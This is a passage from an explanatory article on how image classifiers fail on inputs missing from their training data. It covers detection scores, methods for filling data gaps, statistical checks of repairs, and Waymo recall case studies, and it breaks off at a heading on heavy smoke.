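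Unknown classes are harder to reject when they resemble known ones. In a test with bird species, Vaze and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.3% for unknown species that shared few visual attributes with the known ones, and 79.3% for those that shared more. The number of unknown classes mattered much less. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 on ImageNet lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points.

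*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with far more species and used biological classification to measure similarity. For unknown species from the same genus as a known one, the AUROC of the maximum logit was only 68% for birds and 75% for insects. More distantly related species were generally easier to reject. For the most distant groups, the maximum logit was no longer the best score, and disagreement among five networks worked better.

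### The familiarity hypothesis

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that a low maximum logit mainly reflects a lack of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network learns features that help it recognise its training classes. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of them, so its logits are lower. If no feature responds to what is new about the object, that novelty can't affect the maximum logit.

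Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures of those classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, compared with about 6 for pictures of the other four classes. They then trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on photographs of seven others. They blurred the objects to see which features responded to them rather than to the background. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, weak responses from features that normally indicate the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features combined lowered it by about 1.3.

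They also tested three predictions:

- **The maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't focus on the features relevant to each class.** On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 88% for the maximum logit and 60% for Mahalanobis distance.
- **Hiding a known object should make it look unknown.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
- **Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more features.** Adding 80 classes to a network with 10 known classes raised its AUROC from 76% to 89%.

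The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, a newer version of Mahalanobis distance performed about as well as the maximum logit.

The hypothesis also predicts a failure when a familiar and an unfamiliar object are in the same picture. The familiar object can produce a high logit by itself, so the system accepts the picture. Familiar backgrounds may have a similar effect. Lang and colleagues found that networks trained on birds or insects rejected plants and fungi less reliably than they rejected distant animals, perhaps because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs.

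### The reply from COSTARR

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks often detect something unusual, but the last layer suppresses it. The paper calls this the attenuation hypothesis. Suppose the weights for "cat" are 2 and 0. A cat with features (3, 0.5) and an unknown animal with features (3, 4) both get a "cat" logit of 6, because the zero weight removes the second feature.

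COSTARR recovers this information in three steps:

1. It multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class, then joins these products and the original features into one list, C.
2. It compares C with M, the average list for correctly classified training pictures of that class. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point in the same direction.
3. It multiplies the similarity by λ, the maximum logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

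s(x) = λ × [1 + cos(C, M)] / 2

For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known pictures and 8.14 for unknown pictures that the network confidently assigned to that class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, which separated the two groups much more clearly.

The next table shows accuracy when known and unknown pictures count equally. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the thresholds in advance, using a separate set of unknown pictures. PostMax, the leading earlier method, divides the logit by the overall size of the features. Hiera-H is a much newer network than ResNet-50. NINCO is a picture collection designed to exclude ImageNet classes.

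| Score | ResNet-50, plants | ResNet-50, NINCO | Hiera-H, plants | Hiera-H, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 74.5% | 67.5% | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| Maximum logit | 70.5% | 64.1% | 79.6% | 72.3% |
| PostMax | 76.2% | 62.3% | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| COSTARR | 80.4% | 69.3% | 87.9% | 78.8% |

COSTARR did best in every column, but the choice of network mattered too. Hiera-H with maximum softmax beat ResNet-50 with COSTARR on both collections, which again suggests that a better classifier helps.

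The evidence for combining the two kinds of feature is weaker. On a related measure, Hiera-H scored 80.9% on NINCO with the original features alone and 81.2% with the full method. COSTARR also can't use a feature that the network never learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the training didn't require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

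*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) proposes detecting such cases by measuring how much of the picture a network's computation leaves unexplained. Adding this measure to a familiarity score reduced misses by up to 40% on difficult tests. The method needs a special kind of network, so developers can't simply add it to an existing classifier.

In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) score an input by how much it would add to the diversity of the training features, and report the best results so far on several benchmarks. But the ranking of methods changes with the data. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), one method came first on African animals, with an AUROC of 94.2%, and another on Swedish animals, with 97.8%.

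Small tests can be especially misleading for networks trained with outliers. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped on CIFAR but did worse than ordinary training on the hardest ImageNet test, where the outliers resembled known classes. An "unknown" output combined with PostMax worked well on that test.

Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of the "unknown" pictures in the ImageNet test from Vaze and colleagues overlap with known classes. A system that accepts one of the overlapping pictures as known may be right, so the ImageNet figures from that test may be unreliable.

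### Why detection depends on the kind of gap

The earlier model that tells 1s from 7s mainly by colour shows why a missing combination is hard to detect. Its training data had only red 1s and green 7s. Suppose we also give it a letter O, whose shape resembles neither digit, in red and in a purple that resembles neither colour:

| Input | Logit for "1" minus logit for "7" | Confidence in "1" |
|---|---|---|
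| Red 1, seen in training | 5 | 99.3% |
| Red 7, a missing combination | 4 | 98.2% |
| Purple O, a missing class | 0 | 50% |
| Red O, a missing class | 4.5 | 98.9% |

A threshold of 95% rejects the purple O but accepts the red 7, because red is familiar and strongly suggests "1". It also accepts the red O, so inputs from a missing class can escape detection if they share the feature that the model relies on. A threshold of 99% would reject the red 7, but it would also reject a 1 whose red is 10% fainter than usual, which gets 98.95%.

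Real missing classes vary in the same way. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet networks on microscope images and on rangoli, decorative floor patterns from South Asia, neither of which is an ImageNet class. The networks produced less consistent features for these images than for known classes, and assigned them many unrelated labels. By contrast, *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) reports that an ImageNet network classifies pictures of striped textures with high confidence, although "striped" isn't one of its classes. Automobiles are likely to be difficult for a network trained without them, because their features merge with those of trucks.

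A subgroup missing from the training data can behave like a missing combination. For example, a white dog has many familiar features, and if the system associates them with cats, it will accept the wrong answer.

Conditions missing from the training data can cause both kinds of mistake. Fog or darkness may hide familiar features, so the system rejects a pedestrian it should recognise, much as blurring made known objects look unknown. Rejecting the pedestrian may still be safer than giving a confident wrong answer. But if a dark scene contains clear headlights, the system may accept the picture and overlook the pedestrian. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found that how well a system detects an unfamiliar mark, such as ink on a medical photograph, typically depends on how closely the mark's colour matches the area the classifier relies on.

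Direct comparisons of missing classes and missing combinations are hard to find, but a developer can run one with removal experiments. They would train some networks without any 7s and others without red 7s, set each network's threshold to reject 5% of known validation pictures, and compare how many red 7s each group rejects. For the second group, they would count correctly labelled red 7s separately, since accepting those isn't a miss.

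### Unknown objects in a larger scene

Most of these experiments give one label to a whole picture, but a car's camera system has to find several objects in each scene. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, so that the system can still flag an unfamiliar animal beside a familiar car. This works only if the detector draws a box around the animal.

Detectors usually learn to treat any region without a labelled object as background. If the training pictures contain animals that nobody labelled, the detector learns to ignore them. An animal that it treats as background gets no box, so there is no object score to compare with a threshold.

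The opposite mistake is to give an unknown object a known label, as the grapevine disease detector did with unfamiliar plants. Scoring the boxes may not catch such errors reliably. In Dietterich and Guyer's test, the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 67%, even though each photograph contained just one labelled object.

Segmentation systems label every pixel, so they can label an unknown object as road or split it between several labels. A threshold can flag unfamiliar pixels, but the unknown object usually covers a tiny part of the picture, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose the object covers 2,000 of 2 million pixels, and the system flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It then flags 1,900 pixels on the object and about 20,000 elsewhere. Grouping neighbouring pixels can remove scattered false alarms, but not those that cluster on a shadow or an unusual patch of road.

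### What to do with a rejected input

If there is time, the system can abstain and ask a person, as in the wildlife example. The developer has to check that reviewers can handle the workload. At the 90% threshold they would review 600 photographs, of which only 110 show the missing species, and they may start approving the classifier's suggestions without looking carefully. Hiding the suggested label until reviewers have chosen their own may help.

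A moving car can't just withhold an answer when it encounters an unknown object. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. It therefore needs a fallback that works without the driver, such as slowing down and treating the object as an obstacle. A sensor that measures distance, such as radar, can help because it can detect the object without identifying it.

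False alarms can also be dangerous, for example if they make a car brake suddenly. To reduce them, the system could wait for three unfamiliar video frames in a row before acting, which takes a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second. If each ordinary frame had an independent 5% chance of being flagged as unfamiliar, all three frames would be flagged in only one set of three in 8,000. In practice the reduction would be much smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and so tend to be flagged together.

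The right response also depends on what is unfamiliar. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) notes that a system trained to detect unusual objects may struggle with changes in lighting or viewpoint. The thesis introduces a set of wildlife photographs with several kinds of novelty, and a system that detects a novelty, identifies its type and chooses a response. It might ask an expert for a new label if the species is unknown, while a picture from an infrared camera might be enough for a known species at night.

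The system should save the inputs it rejects, since they may reveal a gap that the developer can fill. But confident mistakes such as the red 7 won't be among them, so someone should also check a random sample of the accepted inputs. In the wildlife example at the 90% threshold, the system accepts 9,400 photographs, and 90 of them show the missing species. A random sample of 300 accepted photographs would include about three of those 90.

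## Filling a gap and checking that it is closed

The most reliable way to fill a gap is usually to collect real examples of the missing inputs. If that is too slow or expensive, a team can generate images, edit the ones it has, adjust the model's outputs or restrict where people use the system.

### Why reweighting can't fill an empty group

Many teams try reweighting first because it needs no new data. It multiplies each group's part of the training loss by a weight, so that rare examples count for more. With a weight of 20, 50 white dogs count as much as 1,000 ordinary examples. But if there are no white dogs, their part of the loss is

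weight × (sum of the losses on zero pictures) = weight × 0 = 0

Giving missing inputs a larger weight changes nothing, because the training data has no examples of them to weight. More elaborate methods look for the mixture of training data on which the model does worst, then train on that mixture. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022; ERM means ordinary training) explains that these methods consider only mixtures that give no weight to inputs absent from the training data.

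Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. Rebalancing the data for the last layer improved accuracy on the worst group by 8.1% on datasets with a shortcut and by 11.9% on datasets with classes of unequal size. On datasets where some attributes had no training examples, it lowered accuracy by 0.4%.

Reweighting the remaining groups can help even when one combination is missing from the training data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) discusses a classifier trained to tell whether a celebrity is blond, using data with no blond women. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups of hair colour and gender was 4.0% with ordinary training and 71.7% with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The only blonds left in the training data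 were men, and giving them more weight probably made the model learn hair colour instead of relying on gender.

### Collecting real examples

Suitable pictures may already exist in someone else's collection. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real pictures retrieved from an existing collection trained better classifiers than generated ones did, partly because generators leave small flaws. Adding any amount of such flaws to the real pictures lowered accuracy at identifying types of aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed until the flaws were fairly strong. But even real photographs too damaged to show the important details of an aircraft were better training data than generated pictures, so flaws can't be the whole explanation.

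The number of examples needed varies greatly between groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model that reads chest X-rays was equally accurate on old patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A model that classifies skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

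Alloula and colleagues think the benefit of extra examples from a group depends on how the starting model represents the groups. If old and young patients with the same diagnosis have similar features, what the model learns from young patients also applies to old ones. They prove a version of this for models that retrain only the last layer, and their experiments show the expected correlation. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the starting model's accuracy on that group reliably predicted the benefit.

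A team could therefore collect a small batch first and check whether its features differ from those of similar pictures before paying for more. But the starting models in this study had been trained on a random sample that included every group, so a group entirely missing from the training data may need more examples.

The gain from each extra example usually shrinks. A common approximation is a power law, such as

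error rate = a / √n

for n examples. If the error rate on pedestrians at night is 20% after 100 examples, this formula gives 10% after 400 and 5% after 1,600, so each halving takes four times as many examples. The first few can matter a great deal. In *Beyond Objects* (2025), a classifier of aircraft types trained on 100 generated pictures per type and a few real ones. Going from 1 to 16 real pictures per type raised its accuracy from 25% to 81%, partly perhaps because the researchers also used the real pictures to improve the generator.

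### Spreading a budget over several gaps

Covering more combinations is usually better than adding pictures of combinations already covered, but a team may still have more gaps than it can fill. Suppose it can collect 300 more pictures. If the power law above applies, using them all for pedestrians at night lowers that error rate from 20% to 10%. If trucks in fog follow the same curve and already have 1,600 examples, using the pictures for them instead lowers their error rate only from 5% to 4.6%.

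Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, tested this approach on robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Each demonstration varied one factor, such as lighting, camera position or table height. The method has four steps:

1. Remove all the demonstrations that vary one factor, or a pair of factors.
2. Add them back in stages, retraining the robot and measuring its success each time. Four stages were often enough.
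3. Fit a power law to the results and use it to predict the gain from further demonstrations.
4. Repeat this for the other factors, then spend the budget where the predicted gain is largest.

The table shows average success rates on five simulated tasks:

| How the team spends the budget | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Equally on all factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |
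| On the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Where the curves predict the largest gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |

Extra data doesn't always help most with the factor on which the robot does worst. However, the method needs some examples of every factor, so a team with an empty group has to collect a trial batch first. The curves may also be less reliable elsewhere. Alloula and colleagues fitted power laws to their groups and found that small changes in the data changed the fit substantially.

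### Generating the missing pictures

A generator trained on the same data as the classifier can have the same gap. Gaudi and colleagues trained an ordinary diffusion model without blond women, then asked it for some. The results included women with beards, since the only blonds it had learned from were men. They then built a version, CoInD, that penalises the model for treating hair colour and gender as connected. They generated 20,000 pictures covering all four groups with each model and trained classifiers on those alone:

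| Training pictures | Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no blond women | Ordinary training | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real, no blond women | Group DRO | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Real, no blond women | Adjusted outputs (explained below) | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Generated, all groups | Ordinary diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Generated, all groups | CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

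CoInD had the highest accuracy on the worst group but the lowest overall accuracy. Gaudi and colleagues took the results for real pictures from another paper, so small differences between the two halves of the table may have other causes.

Generated data is much more useful when a few real examples are available. *From Majority to Minority* (2024) generated pictures of skin lesions for an underrepresented group of skin types. Accuracy improved significantly when the researchers had just a few real pictures from that group, and improved less when they had none.

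Generated pictures also tend to be too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that injury classifiers recognised generated examples more often than comparable real ones. Most of the generated pictures resembled cases the classifiers already handled well, so they added little.

Several studies have looked for the best mixture of real and generated pictures. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), accuracy peaked at 60 to 80 real pictures per 100 generated ones. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) found that accuracy fell significantly once generated pictures replaced more than 60% of the real ones. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026), a moderate number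 of generated faces raised average accuracy per class from 87.2% to 89.2%, and adding more didn't raise it further. That gain is small, given that there were only three training runs and their results varied by about a point. These ratios give no guidance for a group with no real pictures.

The order of training may matter more than the ratio of generated to real data. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 lung scans, divided equally among groups defined by age, sex and diagnosis. They measured how well classifiers detected COVID-19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real training scans averaged 0.78 across ten groups of age and sex, and scored 0.17 on the worst group. Mixing the generated scans with only 500 real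 ones lowered performance, and mixing began to beat the all-real classifier at about 20,000 real scans. But a classifier trained first on generated scans and then fine-tuned on 585 real ones averaged 0.83 and scored 0.52 on the worst group.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold saving in real data, but their generator had itself trained on 62,829 real scans. Their description of the data suggests that the test scans came largely from that set, which could make the result look better than it is. A separate classifier assigned only about a third of the generated scans to the requested age group, compared with the fifth expected from guessing, so the scans may have been less balanced by age than intended.

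### Editing existing pictures

Simple edits to existing data can fill some gaps. A team without red 7s can recolour green ones, because changing the ink doesn't change the digit. The team should give all the digits random colours, so that colour no longer predicts the label. Darkening an image of a daytime street is a poorer substitute for a night image, because it leaves out headlight glare, light from street lamps and low-light camera noise.

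Blending pictures without regard to what is missing is less reliable. Yang and colleagues tested mixup, which averages pairs of pictures and their labels, on three datasets with attributes missing from training. Accuracy on the worst group barely changed on one dataset (76.8% to 76.9%), rose on another (27.7% to 29.8%), and fell on the third (35.0% to 30.0%).

### Adjusting the outputs or narrowing the use

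Changing an output bias can restore a label that the network can already distinguish, as it did for the student network trained without 3s. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to missing combinations. For example, a dataset might show landbirds on land and on water, but waterbirds only on water. An ordinary classifier trained to name both the bird and the background would learn to give "waterbird on land" a probability of zero. The paper's classifier adds a score for the bird, a score for the background and a bias for each pair. After training, the method extrapolates a bias for the missing pair and drops the assumption that pairs are as common in use as in training.

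Like the earlier sum for the features of a red 7, this method works only for combinations that you can build by adding and subtracting those in the data. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their guarantee can't extend further. The method also needs background labels during training, and it can't supply a class or background that is missing from the pictures. In the test without blond women, it raised accuracy on the worst group to 73.3%.

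If none of these repairs is good enough, the team can narrow the permitted use. This is also the quickest way to protect people while data collection continues. For example, the team could restrict a camera system to daylight and enforce the rule with a light sensor. A rule against white dogs would be useless, because the classifier would have to recognise a white dog to apply it.

### Learning from discovered errors

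Two older methods start from the inputs that a model gets wrong in use or testing. Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*, add unlabelled inputs from use to the training data as one extra class. For a digit classifier trained without 7s, the method works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of digits from use and label them all "unknown", even though most are familiar digits.
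2. Divide the training data and the sample into three parts. Train on two parts, classify the third, and repeat until every picture has a prediction.
3. Keep the sampled pictures that the classifier still calls "unknown". A sampled 1 resembles thousands of labelled 1s, so the classifier usually calls it "1". A sampled 7 mainly resembles other sampled 7s, so it stays "unknown".
4. Add the remaining "unknown" pictures to the original training data and retrain.

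The best sample size was 6% to 10% of the test set, depending on the dataset. The test set represented the inputs a classifier would receive in use. A small sample may contain too few 7s, while a large one contains so many familiar digits that the classifier starts labeling those "unknown" too.

On MNIST, the F-measure, which combines precision with the share of each class found, rose from 59.6% to 94.8% with the fewest digits removed and from 21.4% to 96.8% with the most removed. Much of this rise was inevitable, because the original classifier could not label an image "unknown". The method also assumes that unknown classes are clearly separate from known ones. A team can use it to detect that something is missing, but a person still has to look at the pictures and label them.

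Later work has used deployment data to monitor models as well as repair them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, describes a system that compares a disagreement rate on new inputs with the usual rate on validation data, and warns the team if the classifier seems to be getting worse.

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) altered words or characters in validation texts without changing the meaning, then collected the texts that classifiers confidently got wrong. A person or a larger language model, GPT-3.5, suggested why a classifier had failed, proposed another weakness it might have, and wrote new labelled examples of both. These examples added only 2% to the training data.

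Adding examples from GPT-3.5 reduced confident errors by an average of 22% across three tasks and two classifiers, and adding examples from people reduced them by 16%. Adding the misclassified texts themselves, with corrected labels, reduced confident errors by only 7% to 11%. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about a point of the original. The human examples cost $1,072, and the GPT-3.5 examples cost $46. In one of the 12 tests, human examples increased confident errors by 5%, and some participants had misunderstood that task. Lippmann and colleagues counted errors on texts altered by the same programs they had used to find the weaknesses, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of input.

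*Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) extended this approach to models that answer questions about pictures. When the researchers expanded a large existing dataset with examples based on a model's failures, generated pictures generally worked about as well as real ones. This result is more encouraging than the comparison with retrieved photographs, perhaps because the examples targeted known failures.

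### How a repair can go wrong

**The source of the new data can become a shortcut.** In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added data from a second. They tested every model on data from both hospitals, which should have favoured the models trained on both. Yet in 47 of 108 cases (43%), the extra data lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group.

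Differences in disease rates between the hospitals help explain this. In one dataset 6.8% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and in another 1.3%, so a model that recognises the hospital can use it to help guess the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the groups that this shortcut favours and fell on the others. Discarding X-rays until both hospitals had the same share of disease sometimes helped, but sometimes lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group.

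Generated pictures carry the same risk. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on real pictures of its newest classes and generated pictures of its older ones. The model then misclassified real pictures of the older classes as belonging to the newest classes. Similarly, if a team adds generated white dogs but no generated cats, the classifier may learn to label any generated picture a dog. It would then do well on more generated white dogs but still label a real white dog a cat.

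*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) found that adding edited pictures only to underrepresented groups can create such a shortcut, and that using them equally for all groups avoids it. So the team should also add white cats, black dogs and black cats from the same generator.

**Neighbouring classes can get worse.** A classifier that has learned to recognise 7s may start to call some 1s "7". In tests by Yang and colleagues, models with higher accuracy on their worst group tended to have lower precision on their worst class. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) describes a method that greatly improved performance on one neglected group, but a different group then had the worst performance.

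**The repair may cover only the reported case.** Suppose a car misses a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night, and the team adds 500 video frames from that crossing. The car may still miss someone pushing a pram on another street. Repeated vehicle recalls raise the same concern. Before collecting data, the team should write down which other inputs it expects to cause the same failure, then add several of them to the training data and keep others for testing.

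### Checking the repair

The test pictures should come from a different source than the new training data. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test of classifiers for discarded data-centre hardware, has 9,761 scored pictures, but only four come from a source with no labelled pictures in the training data. The paper acknowledges that the test can't measure accuracy on new sources.

To check a repair for white dogs, the team might test:

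- real white dogs from a photographer or website that supplied no training pictures
- cream and spotted dogs, which the repair should also help
- white cats, which the repaired classifier might now call dogs
- all the old test pictures, with results for each class and group
- several models trained with different seeds, since one may pass by luck

Generated test pictures may show only typical cases, but they can help when real ones are scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues found that testing their classifier on generated scans correctly ranked groups by how well it handled them. For the rarest groups, generated scans also gave better estimates of its performance than a small real test set, but real scans gave better estimates for groups that had plenty of them.

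Suppose the repaired classifier gets all 300 white dogs in a new test right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 tests produce no failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of tests. With no failures in 30 tests, the limit is about 10%, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

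The tests have to be independent. If the 300 pictures are video frames of only ten dogs, they may count as little more than ten tests, which would put the limit at about 26%. Running five models on the same 300 pictures doesn't make 1,500 independent tests either.

Repeated attempts also make a passed test weaker evidence that the gap is closed. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing a 300-picture test without a mistake. If a team tries ten repairs that each leave a 1% failure rate, and uses a fresh test for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same pictures is worse, because the team can choose a repair that works on those pictures but not on others. The team should therefore save one test set for the version it intends to release.

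Even then, the 1% limit applies only to inputs like those tested. If all 300 dogs were photographed indoors, it doesn't cover photos of white dogs in snow.

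## Gaps in deployed systems: roads, faces and medical images

Outsiders can rarely run a removal experiment on a product in use, because the company usually keeps the model and its training data private. When a driverless car or a medical program keeps failing on one kind of input, outsiders have to infer the cause from incident reports and tests of the finished product. The cause may be a gap in the training data, but it may also be a blocked sensor, or a bad rule that the software followed after recognising the situation.

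### Flooded roads

Recent failures of driverless taxis are well documented because manufacturers must report safety defects to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software in these taxis detects what is around the car, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. A gap in the training pictures affects detection first, so the first question about a failure is whether the car detected the hazard.

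On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The fault seems to lie in how the car responded to the water, so more pictures of floods might not have helped. But planning software can also learn from examples, and Waymo may have had too few recordings of drivers stopping for floods.

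On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its taxis were entering flooded streets. The first restrictions may have been too narrow, although some of those streets may have been slower roads, which the recall didn't cover.

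### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a repair

Waymo's problems with freeway construction offer a rare chance to compare failures before and after a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

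Waymo had installed new software on its driverless fleet by 29 June. In the autumn its cars entered closed lanes again, and on 19 November it filed a second recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes 11 incidents, none of which caused a collision or injury. The Vietnamese newspaper article *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, published by Tiền Phong, adds details from the filing.

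| | June recall | November recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Entries described | 13, on three days in April and May | 8 from 1 October to 6 November, and 3 on 9 November |
| Defect | Car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive at speed | Car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving |
| Explanation | Too much priority for avoiding other hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both | In the first eight cases, failure to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles |
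| Remedy | New software for recognition, priorities and speed, better information about planned closures, and more remote help | No driverless freeway trips while Waymo develops a final remedy |

The same kind of failure recurred, judging by the cars' behavior, when three taxis entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, much as others had in May. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and told CBS News that the new incidents had followed corrective actions for the earlier ones. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in other states too.

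The public accounts don't establish whether the same part of the software failed. The June report gives two explanations joined by "and/or", and only one of them, a failure to recognise the zone, suggests a gap in the training data. That failure could also have other causes, such as signs that were hard to see.

Some of the autumn incidents may also have involved situations that the June repair didn't cover. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, a situation that a system could misread even if it recognised cones perfectly. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in such a "traffic break" zigzag slowly across all the lanes to keep drivers behind them.

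Waymo also limited where its cars could operate, but its first change was not enough. According to Tiền Phong, the company made that change on 6 November to keep the cars away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned construction zone on 9 November, and Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days.

**The counts don't show whether the repair made the failure rarer.** The 13 entries in spring happened on only three days, and several cars may have met the same cones, so they are not 13 independent tests. The number of closed freeway lanes the cars met is also unknown. In May, Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provided over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). At that rate it would have completed about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or roughly 260,000 for each closed-lane entry. But most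 trips never come near a closed freeway lane. If the cars met 11,000 closed lanes in that time, they failed at one in 1,000, but if they met only 110, they failed at one in ten.

### The record on ordinary roads

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's taxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries, although some critics want more testing before they accept such claims. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

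The average crash rate can be low even when the failure rate in closed lanes is high, just as a digit classifier can score 99% on a test without 7s. Crash rates also exclude the closed-lane incidents, because none of them ended in a collision. The average for all roads doesn't measure the risk to construction workers in a closed lane.

### Hand signals and school buses

Waymo's other November recall also covered 4,488 vehicles, but in this one there is good evidence that the car recognised what it saw. On 8 May, a Waymo taxi reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and once the intersection looked clear, the car drove on and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

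Tiền Phong reports that Waymo concluded the software stopped following the officer's instruction once the officer was hidden. More still pictures of hand signals would not have fixed this, because the car had already read the signal correctly. Video of officers who disappear from view and reappear might have helped, if Waymo trains that part of the system on video. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September. Waymo finished on 6 November, so the recall mostly records a repair already made. Waymo linked only this crash to the defect, so the crash is evidence of a weakness but not of a cluster of failures.

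An earlier recall suggests that a rule may have caused failures around school buses. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then set off again while the lights were still flashing. It also mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Such a feature may have made cars move away from buses they had recognised correctly.

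That repair may have failed too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating nearly 3,000 vehicles over school bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

### Heavy smoke

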